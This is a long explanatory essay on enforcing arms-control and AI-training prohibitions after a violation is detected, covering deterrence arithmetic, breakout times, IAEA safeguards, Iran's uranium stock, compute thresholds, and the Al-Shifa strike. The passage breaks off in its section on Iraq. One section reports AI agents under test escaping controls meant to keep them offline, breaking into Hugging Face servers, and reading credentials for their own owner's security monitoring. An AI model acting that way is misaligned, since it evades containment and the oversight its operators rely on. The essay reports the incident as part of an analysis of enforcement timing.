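# From detection to intervention: the force, speed and reach needed to stop violations of a prohibition

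## What has to happen after a violation is detected

In arms control, enforcement means whatever governments or international bodies do to bring a party back into compliance after it has broken an agreement. It follows verification, which uses satellites, seismographs and inspectors to look for breaches. These agreements mostly ban or limit nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and in recent years some people have proposed similar limits on the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Detecting a breach does not by itself end it. Somebody still has to prove the finding, decide to act on it, and have the means to reach the activity. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) points out that scholars have written less about compliance than about how to negotiate and verify treaties.

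The best-known statement of the problem is "After Detection—What?", an article the American strategist Fred Iklé published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961. The great powers were then negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and they argued mostly about whether instruments could detect a secret explosion. Iklé thought detection was at most half the problem. He wrote that a government that expects to be caught may cheat anyway if it believes it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes the passage at length. A violator can discourage a reaction by making the danger or likely losses too great for others to attempt it. It can circumvent a reaction by arranging things so that the reaction misses its target, or absorb one by enduring the harm and carrying on.

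### Restorative and punitive measures

In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a memorandum for the RAND research institute, Iklé (1960) sorted the consequences of a detected violation into four kinds: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and measures that go beyond restoration.

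He expected little from the first two. He wrote in 1961 that world opinion is weak because "memory is so short". The injured government usually has other dealings with the violator and may not want to disrupt them over something already done. Economic and political sanctions would impress a cautious cheat more than an adventurous one, and he doubted that they would hold up without military measures behind them.

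Iklé separated restorative military measures from punitive ones. A country that responds to another's secret test by resuming its own tests until it has caught up is taking a restorative measure. Such measures do little to deter cheating, because they offer the cheat a bet that Iklé summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". The cheat gets ahead if nobody notices or manages to respond, and otherwise ends up where it would have been without a treaty.

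A little arithmetic (not Iklé's) makes the point sharper. Let G be what the violator gains if no effective response comes, L what it loses if one does, and p the chance that a violation is both detected and answered. The expected value of cheating is

(1 − p)G − pL.

If the response to a violation only restores the earlier situation, the penalty L is zero, and a violator can expect to gain from cheating unless a response is certain (p = 1). Deterrence requires L to exceed G(1 − p)/p, where G is the gain from cheating. If inspectors catch nine violations in ten but governments act on only half of those, p is 0.45 and the penalty must be more than 1.2 times the gain. Perfect inspection would raise p only to 0.5, so the penalty would still have to exceed the gain. If inspectors still caught nine in ten but governments acted on nine in ten of those, the required penalty would fall to less than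 a quarter of the gain. These figures illustrate Iklé's complaint about the test-ban debate, that beyond a certain point better detection is the wrong priority.

Punitive measures, in Iklé's sense, leave the violator worse off than if it had never cheated. He meant rearmament, in which the injured country drops negotiated restraint, spends more on defence, and accepts a more dangerous competition. He was writing about the Soviet Union when mutual assured destruction (each side's ability to destroy the other even after suffering a first strike) was coming into view, which Roberts notes ruled out punitive military action. Iklé called rearmament a "double sacrifice", and a potential cheat has to believe that the other side will make it. That is hard to believe of a democracy in peacetime, and Iklé himself was pessimistic.

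### What forty years changed

Roberts, a defence analyst, revisited the article in 2001 and counted nine changes since its publication. Several favoured the enforcer, the party that acts to stop a violation. The United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many of which had standing bodies to handle complaints. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council had declared in 1992 that they would treat the spread of weapons of mass destruction as a threat to the peace, a finding that allows the Council to authorise force. The worst violators were now Iraq and North Korea, and neither could destroy the United States. Roberts therefore restored pre-emptive strikes to the list of possible responses when a clear violation also posed an imminent threat.

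Other changes made enforcement harder. A nuclear test either happens or does not, but defensive work in biology is hard to distinguish from offensive work, and much of the relevant equipment is in private industry. When a treaty has many members, a violation also threatens some of them more than others. Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's. If a breach threatens only a few members, a coalition willing to act may not form.

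After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council agreed that Iraq must give up its unconventional weapons, and for several years it backed the inspectors. Then some permanent members began to want the oil trade back. By early 1998, on Roberts's account, Baghdad had divided the Council enough to ensure that no military action would follow its obstruction. This division discouraged a reaction, in Iklé's sense, because the Council's members would have had to agree on one.

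Roberts concluded that the context had changed fundamentally but "the problem itself has changed hardly at all". He found few cases in which anyone had restored compliance without regime change in the offending country.

Koch and colleagues, funded by the US Defense Department, reached a similar conclusion seventeen years later after studying four long cases. Germany's evasion of the Versailles disarmament clauses went unresolved and helped bring on the Second World War. The Soviet Union peacefully gave up an illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk after more than six years of American insistence and after Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power. The Iraqi case ended with the 2003 invasion, at a cost they call enormous, and the North Korean case had not ended when they wrote. In three of the four cases, the violator generally cared far more about its violation than the enforcers cared about stopping it.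 They also suggest that the threat of attack or occupation may be the most effective way to make such violators comply, though they judge the 1998 bombing of Iraq counterproductive.

Koch and colleagues concede that their evidence is biased because they chose only cases of cheating. Their sample leaves out governments that complied because they feared a response. The four cases therefore provide a good deal of evidence about how hard it is to turn back a determined violator, but rather little about how often the prospect of a response prevents a violation.

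### Physical denial and punishment

Both of Iklé's categories, catching up with the violator and making it regret cheating, apply only if the enforcer can live with the violation for a while. Some violations are too dangerous for that, so it is also necessary to distinguish physical denial from punishment. Physical denial stops the activity itself by seizing, disabling or destroying the equipment and other things it needs. Punishment, such as trade sanctions, penalizes the violator without necessarily stopping the activity. An air strike can be either, depending on whether it hits the forbidden plant or something else the government values.

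Punishing violators after the fact is often enough. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of greenhouse gases. Dangerous concentrations take time to build up, so a state can fine polluters later, and it matters little if a few escape.

Denial is the only adequate response when the harm is irreversible or the violator does not fear the penalty. Finkelstein (1962) made a version of the first point in *Arms inspection*. He thought punishment was the least convincing reason for responding to a violation, well behind deterring the next one and repairing the damage, and he added that some violations leave nothing to repair. Even excellent evidence of a violation would do the victims little good if a rival had already deployed enough weapons to overturn the balance of power. A violator may not fear the penalty because he expects to die anyway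 or thinks success is worth any punishment. In the arithmetic above, L does not deter him, so the enforcer can only reduce G, by making sure that the project never succeeds.

Denial can also deter, since few people start an expensive project that they expect to lose halfway through. An enforcer can impose sanctions years after a violation, but denial requires seizing the equipment within the breakout time, the interval between the start of a violation and the point where stopping it no longer prevents the harm.

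Cold War analysts had some reason to worry less about this deadline. *Technology and politics*, a chapter in a 1985 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), ridicules a scenario in which the Soviet Union hides 500 multiple-warhead missiles in ordinary-looking sheds. It argues that the more a violation matters militarily, the harder it is to keep secret. That was a sensible rule for two countries with enormous arsenals, because only an enormous violation could change the military balance between them. It is not reassuring about a technology with which a small hidden effort could do enormous damage.

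### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom's paper on that kind of technology makes the strongest modern case that someone might need the power to stop every violation. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). He hypothesises that the urn also holds at least one black ball, a technology that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world first leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

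The default condition has three features. First, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups on their own territory from doing illegal things. Second, states have no reliable way to solve coordination problems with each other when vital security interests are at stake. Third, human motives vary so widely that, among billions of people, some would always be willing to destroy civilisation even if it greatly harmed them. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual".

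Bostrom's main illustration is an imagined history in which anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. We were lucky, he says, that a real bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to make. In the imagined history, deterrence fails even if the police catch every culprit, because some people (the residual) do not care about being caught. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of such people might cut the risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows in advance how many it would take to cause a disaster with a technology not yet invented, and the answer could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude.

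After detecting a violation, the enforcer still has to stop it. "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" defines preventive policing as a state's capacity to watch its people closely enough to stop, with extremely high reliability, anybody who begins preparing an act of mass destruction. In the extreme version, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software checks the feed in real time. The paper defines global governance as the capacity to make states cooperate where vital interests are at stake, even when they have strong incentives to cheat or to stay out.

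Some dangers require only domestic policing or only global governance. Policing is enough if the danger comes from individuals and every state is willing to control them. If the danger comes from states, as with a weapon that gives an advantage to whoever strikes first, better domestic policing does not help and the remedy has to be global. A biological technology with which one malicious person could kill billions requires both. Every state must police its own territory almost perfectly, and global governance is needed to guarantee this because a single state that declines exposes everybody else. A state may decline for decent reasons, such as a constitutional right to privacy, but Bostrom still compares it to a failed state that harbours pirates and says that other states would have grounds for complaint.

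He also thinks the world cannot safely wait to build them until they are needed. International agreements can take decades, while a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond.

Bostrom treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question and claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. Bostrom himself lists serious dangers in his remedies, including despotism that nobody can overthrow and a world government captured by a bad ideology. The hypothesis need not be true of technology in general to matter for enforcement, because one technology with these properties is enough to create the problem. The larger gap is that Bostrom, as he acknowledges, says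 very little about the difficulties of building such capacities. His paper establishes what an enforcer would have to achieve but mostly leaves open how it could.

### Four kinds of violator

The answer depends heavily on who is breaking the rule and where. Four cases cover most of the ground.

The easiest violation to stop is one by a private group in a cooperative state, such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that sought nuclear and biological weapons in the 1990s. The host state (the state where the activity takes place) has courts and police, and a strong interest in using them. Once it knows about the violation, no foreign force is needed.

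A group in a weak state may be no stronger than one in a strong state, but the local government cannot reach it or does not control the area. Al-Qaeda was roughly in this position in Afghanistan before 2001, although the authorities there were also sheltering it. In such cases outsiders may have to act, with or without the government's invitation.

The violator may also be a state without nuclear weapons, such as Iraq in the 1990s or Iran, whose enrichment sites Israel and the United States bombed in 2025. Such a state has an army, air defences and territory in which to hide things, and its police will not arrest the project's managers, but outsiders can still attack it without risking their own destruction.

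They cannot be sure of that with a nuclear-armed state. Iklé was writing about this case, and his verb "discourage" applies most strongly to it. A country can also move into this category, as North Korea did. It had not tested a bomb by the crisis of the early 1990s, and it exploded its first in 2006. An enforcer that waits too long may therefore face a nuclear-armed violator.

### Uranium and AI models

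Physical denial also depends on what there is to seize or destroy, and two technologies come up again and again.

Natural uranium is mostly the isotope U-238. Only about 0.7% is U-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs. Enrichment means raising that share. The usual method is to turn uranium into a gas and spin it in a long series of centrifuges, each of which slightly raises the share of U-235, the lighter isotope. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5%. Uranium at 20% or more counts as highly enriched, and weapons-grade uranium is around 90%. The same kind of centrifuge can produce all of these levels, so an enrichment plant is not proof of a weapons programme.

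A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the system turns an input into an output. During training, computers run the model over huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its outputs. For the most capable models, this takes many thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. The chips are housed in data centres, which are large buildings with heavy power supplies and cooling. Many proposed limits take the form of a compute threshold, which caps the number of calculations that anyone may use to train a model.

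Both technologies therefore depend on big, expensive equipment that an enforcer could in principle find and disable, but their products differ. Enriched uranium is a physical material, so seizing it deprives the owner of it. A trained model's weights are a computer file that somebody can copy to another country before the police or the bombers arrive, and running the model takes far less hardware than training it did. Destroying the data centre may stop the project if it happens before training ends, but may accomplish very little even a day later.

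## How much time an enforcer has

An enforcer that relies on physical denial has to finish before the breakout time runs out. The condition is

breakout time > time to detect + time to confirm + time to authorise + time to act.

The right-hand side is the response time. An enforcer that discovers a six-month project after five months has one month left. Adding up the four terms slightly overstates the time needed, because the last three can overlap. An air force can move its aircraft while inspectors are still testing a sample, and a council can vote beforehand on what to do if the sample is positive.

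The slowest step differs from field to field. When inspectors have good access to nuclear material, governments and councils usually take longer to agree on a reaction than inspectors take to notice a diversion. With hidden AI chips, detection is the slow step because the chips are hard to find. In the one large attack so far by AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own), working out whose agents they were took the longest. With a pathogen, the drive to the laboratory alone may take too long.

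### Significant quantities and conversion times

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons, and it has quantified the detection term. Its unit is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of the isotope U-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of U-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20%.

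The second number is the conversion time, how long a state would need to turn a given material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA assumes the worst case, in which the workshops exist, the staff have practised on dummy material, and the non-nuclear parts are ready and tested. But it leaves out the time needed to move the material to the workshop and to assemble the weapon.

The IAEA uses conversion times to help decide how often to inspect. The 2001 edition of the glossary lists the agency's timeliness goals, which are its target times for detecting an abrupt diversion in a state where the agency has not ruled out undeclared nuclear work.

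| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | one month |
| The same, in chemical compounds | 1–3 weeks | one month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | three months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 3–12 months | one year |

In the top row, inspectors who met their goal exactly might not discover a theft of bomb-grade metal until about three weeks after the thieves had finished the parts. Cochran (2005), a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, called this gap puzzling in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. He thought the 7–10 days realistic, since by his reconstruction Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He added that inspectors visit less often than the goals require,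 because the agency is short of money and member states resist.

His more serious objection was that even a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to stop a state from making a weapon, and that the IAEA's staff could not write their report and get it through the agency's Board of Governors to the UN Security Council in the time available. If he is right, inspecting more often would close the gap in the table but would not stop the state from making a weapon, unless some government were prepared to act outside the usual procedure.

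Iran is a recent example of how slow the procedure can be. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*, the Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in 20 years. By then, inspectors had been shut out of its main enrichment sites for more than a year. Israel and the United States had bombed those sites in June 2025 without waiting for a referral.

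Cochran also disputes the size of the significant quantity. He estimates that a 20-kiloton bomb takes about 16 kg of highly enriched uranium if the designers are not very skilled and about 5 kg if they are. The Council has proposed cutting the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. Smaller quantities would take less time to divert and process.

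### Iran's 440.9 kg

The Associated Press (2026) reported in *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all uranium enrichment* that the last Iranian stock the IAEA could account for included 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That uranium contains about 265 kg of U-235, or 10.6 significant quantities of 25 kg each, which is the source of the familiar estimate of ten bombs. The estimate counts only material, and Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has stressed that it does not mean Iran has a weapon.

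By the time uranium is enriched to 60% U-235, nearly all the work of reaching 90% is done. Natural uranium has 993 atoms of U-238 for every 7 of U-235. At 60%, only about 5 of those 993 are left, and reaching 90% means removing 4 more.

Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). Making P kg of product and W kg of waste from F kg of feed takes

P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x)),

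and p, w and f are the shares of U-235 in the product, the waste and the feed. The table below applies this formula, assuming that the waste still contains 0.3% U-235. The last column is for a small plant that does 5,000 SWU a year. Such a plant can make about 25 kg of 90% uranium a year from natural uranium, and Cochran cites an estimate that it would need less than 100 kilowatts of power and 500 square metres of floor, about two tennis courts.

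| Enrichment of the feed | U-238 atoms per 7 of U-235 | Work to 90% already done | Time to make 25 kg at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 993 | 0% | about a year |
| 3.67% | 184 | 64% | about four months |
| 20% | 28 | 90% | about five weeks |
| 60% | 5 | 98% | about eight days |

An operator in a hurry would leave more U-235 in the waste to finish even sooner. A plant with twice the capacity would take half the time.

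Enriching the uranium for one bomb would take eight days and turning it into metal parts one to three weeks, for a total of two to four weeks. This estimate depends on all the IAEA's assumptions about practised staff and ready workshops, and after the bombing few people outside Iran can know whether they hold. Before June 2025 the IAEA was inspecting Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. If Iran had started making a bomb at one of those plants, inspectors would probably have noticed within days, leaving governments two or three weeks to respond. By November 2026 the agency had been unable to say where the stock was for more than a year. Detection used to be the quickest step, but it now depends on spies and satellites, and nobody can estimate how long it would take.

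### Training runs

The best-developed proposal for AI is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the development of AI much more capable than people. The draft agreement forbids training runs of more than 10^24 calculations and requires approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It also forbids keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored data centres. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

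The two limits are linked because the time a run takes is the number of calculations divided by the speed of the hardware. An H100 can do at most about 10^15 calculations a second in the usual 16-bit format. In practice much of that capacity goes unused, so 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second is a fair working figure. Sixteen chips then need 10^24 / (16 × 4 × 10^14) seconds, or about five years. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume a higher rate of use and a less precise 8-bit format, which the chip handles twice as fast.

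| Chips | Time for 10^24 calculations | Can outsiders find the site? (Scher and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | perhaps very hard |
| 1,000 | 1 month | unclear |
| 10,000 | 3 days | probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | easy |

Large clusters lose some efficiency, so a violator would need slightly longer than the lower rows show. A project small enough to hide takes years, which gives an enforcer plenty of time to act if it learns of the project, but one large enough for satellites to see may still finish within days.

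The draft therefore puts inspectors and monitoring equipment inside the big data centres, so that detection there should take hours at most. But if one party suspects an undeclared site, the United States and China must both agree to an inspection, and the host state then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. If a run takes three days, a third of it can pass in those 24 hours, before anyone has confirmed a violation.

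Scher and colleagues set the limit of 10^24 calculations below the level at which they expect danger with current methods, so passing it would not in itself be a catastrophe. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that people already use, took about three times as many calculations. If the danger began at a hundred times the limit, the 10,000 chips would need over nine months to reach it, and the limit would serve as an early warning, with months left to intervene. But nobody knows where the danger begins, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

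An enforcer also has less time each year, because researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer calculations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number falls by a factor of three a year. After five years at that rate, training that now takes 10^24 calculations would take about 4 × 10^21, which the 16 permitted chips could do in a week. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates of the yearly factor that range from 3 to 60. At 60, after only one year, a run that now takes those chips five years would take them a month.

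A violator can exploit this by waiting. If the factor is three, someone with 16 chips would finish soonest by waiting about a year and a half and then training for eleven months with the better methods. The whole project takes under two and a half years, and for most of it there is nothing to detect. This is one reason the draft agreement also bans research into more efficient training, a much more intrusive rule than a limit on chips.

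An enforcer also has less time because a violator can start from an existing model and train it further. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that had taken more than 10^24 calculations to train, and many of them have published weights. The draft caps such further training at 10^23 calculations, which would take 10,000 chips about seven hours, or 16 chips six months.

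If somebody has already trained a dangerous model, there may be no breakout time left. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest published models take up about one terabyte, which a ten-gigabit connection can transfer in under 15 minutes. Nobody could later prove to a rival state that every copy was gone. A model able to do AI research would be especially troublesome because its owner could use it to find more efficient training methods without another large training run. Barnett concludes that governments should aim to prevent the training of such models, since controlling their use afterwards is far harder.

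### Buying time in advance

Since councils are hard to speed up, designers of agreements often try to lengthen the time a violator needs. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, now defunct, limited enrichment to 3.67%. In the table above, that limit leaves the small plant with about four months of further work instead of eight days. The type of equipment also affects how much time an enforcer has. A gaseous diffusion plant, the older technology, needs months to reach full output after its owner reconfigures it, while a centrifuge plant needs hours. Centrifuges replaced gaseous diffusion because they use far less power, but the change shortened the warning time.

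The AI draft has similar provisions. Its governing council may cap yearly production of AI chips to prevent a country from stockpiling them, leaving the agreement and immediately starting to train. Chips must be kept in a limited number of declared places, where others can monitor them and, if necessary, disable them. Scher and colleagues also considered scrapping existing chips and the factories that make them. A state that broke out would then need perhaps a decade or more to rebuild, which might be long enough even for the Security Council. They decided against it because the world would lose the use of today's AI systems, and they are optimistic that good verification and political will can make the shorter time sufficient.

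Gaining time this way lets inspectors count centrifuges and chips without rushing, and the enforcer does not need to keep forces on permanent alert. But everyone who obeys the rules pays for it every year, in more expensive fuel or idle hardware, whether or not anyone cheats. The extra time also tends to shrink as stocks grow and methods improve, and a party can withdraw, as happened with the 2015 agreement.

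### When only hours are left

Some violations leave an enforcer little time, however the prohibition is designed. In Bostrom's worst case, one person could use a biological technology to kill billions. Once a pathogen that spreads by itself has been released, seizing the laboratory cannot stop it, so the breakout time ends at the release. Preparation might take weeks, but much of it would look like ordinary laboratory work. After the plan became recognisable, an observer might have only hours or minutes to prevent the release.

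Bostrom's surveillance would therefore need police within reach of everyone, with permission to break down a door based on what a camera has just shown. A team that has to wake a judge for a warrant will arrive too late. Enforcers may have more time at other stages, though, such as the sale of the necessary equipment.

Software can also act faster than institutions. On 11–13 July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others. Fortune (2026), using dates from Hugging Face, dates the start of the attack to 9 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing the hacking abilities of several models, mainly an unreleased one, and they got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet.

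According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the agents took less than 13 hours to gain administrator control of several groups of Hugging Face servers. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that autonomous AI agents had attacked it, and OpenAI contacted the company to ask whether OpenAI was affected too. On 19 July OpenAI found a break-in on its internal systems. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords and other credentials, learned that they had already been cancelled, and only then realised that the two incidents were the same.

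OpenAI took seven days after the attack ended to learn that its own agents were responsible. It owned the machines the agents ran on and needed nobody's permission to switch them off, so authorisation and action would have taken minutes. Nearly all of the delay came from detecting the problem and confirming the cause. The danger continued in the meantime, and on 19 July OpenAI's agents identified a security flaw in a machine underlying their test environment, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

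Hugging Face, the victim, did better, noticing the intrusion and cancelling the credentials without knowing who was behind it. That limited the damage, but it could only lock the agents out, and they could go elsewhere until their owner stopped them. The incident was an accident at a company that was not looking for a violation, so a prepared inspectorate would probably need less time. But the agents were not trying to build anything that would outlast the discovery, and a treaty body would start with much less access to the logs than OpenAI had.

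### Delegated and automatic responses

The obvious remedy is to let junior staff or a machine decide. OpenAI chose a mixture of the two after the July attack. CyberScoop reports that staff will get an alert within 30 minutes of a detected problem, and that the work will pause automatically if nobody resolves it.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues delegates some powers of the same kind. Its technical staff may order a pause in a training run that shows worrying signs. The director-general may tighten the compute threshold at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days without the council's approval, and any council member can veto it. The draft also foresees chips that the council can disable remotely, almost instantly. But the council decides by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so this speed would be of little use if the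 two rival governments were slow to agree.

Under one clause, a group of chips must be turned off if the technical body cannot get sufficient assurance that it is free of prohibited work, and must stay off until the body can. This removes most of the confirmation step, because the enforcer no longer has to prove a violation. It saves a lot of time and shifts the burden of every doubtful case to the owner.

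An enforcer that skips confirmation mainly loses protection against its own mistakes. The IAEA's statistical tests for missing material are usually set to allow a false alarm up to 5% of the time, and staff investigate alarms before anybody accuses a government. If each of the roughly 700 facilities the agency monitors took one such test a year, there would be up to 35 false alarms. If there were also one real diversion, and the test had a 90% chance of catching it, about 35 of every 36 alarms could be false. That error rate is tolerable when staff investigate each alarm, but not when an alarm automatically triggers an air strike.

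How much a false alarm matters depends on whether the response can be undone. A company that pauses a training run by mistake loses a few hours of computing, so it can tolerate dozens of false alarms to catch one real problem. Switching off a data centre that hospitals and banks depend on is a more serious mistake, but still a temporary one. It seems reasonable to automate reversible responses like these and to keep people in charge of any that kill or destroy. But the shortest deadlines may require lethal or destructive responses, such as an armed raid on a suspected pathogen laboratory.

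An automatic system also gives outsiders something to manipulate. A violator who knows the trigger can stay just below it, and an enemy of an innocent party can try to set it off. Tampering with the sensors is plausible too. Axios reports that the 956 stored secrets OpenAI's agents read in July included sensor credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool.

Governments join enforcement schemes partly because they expect a say before anyone uses force, especially against themselves or their friends. If an official or a program can act without their consent, some will refuse to join, and others will join but keep their most sensitive sites out of inspectors' reach. The resulting delay in detecting violations may be longer than the time saved in authorisation.

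Delegation has one advantage besides speed. A violator can discourage a reaction, in Iklé's sense, by frightening the people who have to order it, but not if a timer triggers the response. However, the violator also can't stop such a response by offering to give up at the last moment, unless somebody has kept the authority to call it off.

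## Proving the violation and authorising action

An enforcer that waits for better evidence makes fewer mistakes, but waiting uses up breakout time. Early in a secret project there may be little to see besides an odd purchase or a guarded building, and innocent firms have those too. By the time the evidence is conclusive, the violator may have moved the material or finished the work. The first piece of evidence often proves less than it seems to, and how long the enforcer should wait depends partly on how much it does prove.

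### How often an alarm is right

Suppose inspectors monitor 1,000 sites, of which 5 are in violation. Their test catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of compliant sites. It will flag about 4.5 of the sites in violation and about 20 of the 995 compliant ones, so only about 18% of flagged sites are in violation. False alarms outnumber real detections, despite the low error rate, because there are so many more compliant sites.

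A second check with the same accuracy helps enormously, provided that its mistakes are independent of the first one's.

| Checks that flag the site | Guilty sites | Innocent sites | Chance of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.5 | 19.9 | 18% |
| Two, independent | 4.05 | 0.4 | 91% |
| Two, the second repeating half the false alarms | 4.05 | 10 | 29% |

The last row shows what might happen if two laboratories tested the same contaminated sample. Even a good second check takes time, and an enforcer that requires both checks to be positive will miss nearly one violation in five instead of one in ten.

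O'Neill (1991) explains in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* that, in general, the odds of guilt after seeing the evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by how much likelier the evidence is if the site is guilty than if it is innocent. Here the odds are 5/995 × 90/2, or about 0.23 to 1. An analyst who already thought a site as likely guilty as not would be 98% sure of its guilt after the same alarm. Two analysts can therefore agree about the evidence and reason correctly, yet still disagree about guilt.

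The decision to act also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Let p be the chance of guilt, C the harm done by acting against an innocent site, and D the harm that acting prevents at a guilty one. Acting is better than doing nothing if pD > (1 − p)C. If the chance of guilt is 18%, D has to be more than about 4.5 times C, while at 91% a tenth of C is enough. With a catastrophic technology D is huge, so this rule can justify acting on very weak evidence. But the rule compares acting only with doing nothing. If there is time for another inspection, inspecting again is usually better than striking a site that has an 18% chance of being guilty.

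O'Neill also shows that better verification can make an alarm less convincing. Suppose new equipment catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags only 1% of innocent sites, and that this deters four of the five violators. An alarm is now right only about 9% of the time, because hardly anyone is cheating. American officials in the 1980s wanted systems that would leave them in little doubt, and O'Neill thought this was the wrong goal. His result depends on violators responding to the risk of being caught. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, finds that designers should count on deterrence only if the other party is likely enough to be deterrable.

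An inspector can correctly detect a violation and still misjudge the government's intentions. The SIPRI study, which sorts violations by how deliberate they are, mentions samples of biological toxins that became known in 1975. CIA researchers had kept them despite President Nixon's order to destroy all such stocks. A foreign inspector who found them could easily have inferred a secret government programme.

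### The Al-Shifa plant, 1998

On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. Thirteen days later American ships fired cruise missiles at al-Qaeda camps in Afghanistan and at Al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum, Sudan. According to intelligence reports described by the 9/11 Commission (2004), the plant was making a nerve gas ingredient with Osama bin Laden's money. The main physical evidence was a soil sample from near the plant. The CIA said it contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX.

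Mary McCarthy, who handled intelligence programmes on the National Security Council staff, initially warned that the government would need "much better intelligence on this facility" before considering an attack. Her superior, Sandy Berger, wondered what would happen if they spared the plant and somebody released nerve gas in the New York subway two weeks later. He was weighing very large potential damage against an uncertain probability. Senior State Department officials believed they had independent confirmation, but the 9/11 Commission thinks these officials and the White House staff were probably relying on the same report.

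Journalists who visited the ruins saw what looked like a harmless factory. The 9/11 Commission found that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment, although President Clinton and his advisers still defended it. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) reports that the plant's owner paid European laboratories to test samples from the site. Their experiments showed that less than 2% of the EMPTA added to Sudanese soil could be recovered after five days, but its first breakdown product probably lasts for years. The laboratories found neither chemical in the site samples. The absence of EMPTA means little because it decays so fast, but the absence of the breakdown product is harder to explain if the plant had been making or using EMPTA. The fast decay also casts some doubt on the American result, since analysts reportedly tested that sample a month after it was collected.

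The owner had an obvious interest in these findings, and a neutral laboratory would have been more convincing. But Human Rights Watch noted in its report on Sudan that the United States refused to allow independent analysis of its sample and rejected Sudan's call for a UN investigation, and that the Security Council never took up the request.

An article in The New York Review of Books argues, however, that court testimony by Jamal al-Fadl, an al-Qaeda defector, partly supports the claim that the group was involved in making chemical weapons in Khartoum. Even if al-Fadl was right about the city, the Americans may have hit the wrong building. The Los Angeles Times (1998) reported that UN inspectors had been suspicious of a smaller, more heavily guarded site elsewhere in Khartoum.

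The owners sued the United States for compensation and defamation. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in an opinion by Judge Griffith (2010), ruling that it raised a political question, which American judges leave to the President and Congress. Roberts lists the strike among several episodes that made American allies distrust American evidence. He adds that other governments may find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to join in punishing anyone.

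### Iraq, 2003

Before the invasion of March 2003, the American and British governments believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They had reason to think this likely even before weighing new intelligence, because Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and had hidden a biological programme from inspectors until 1995.

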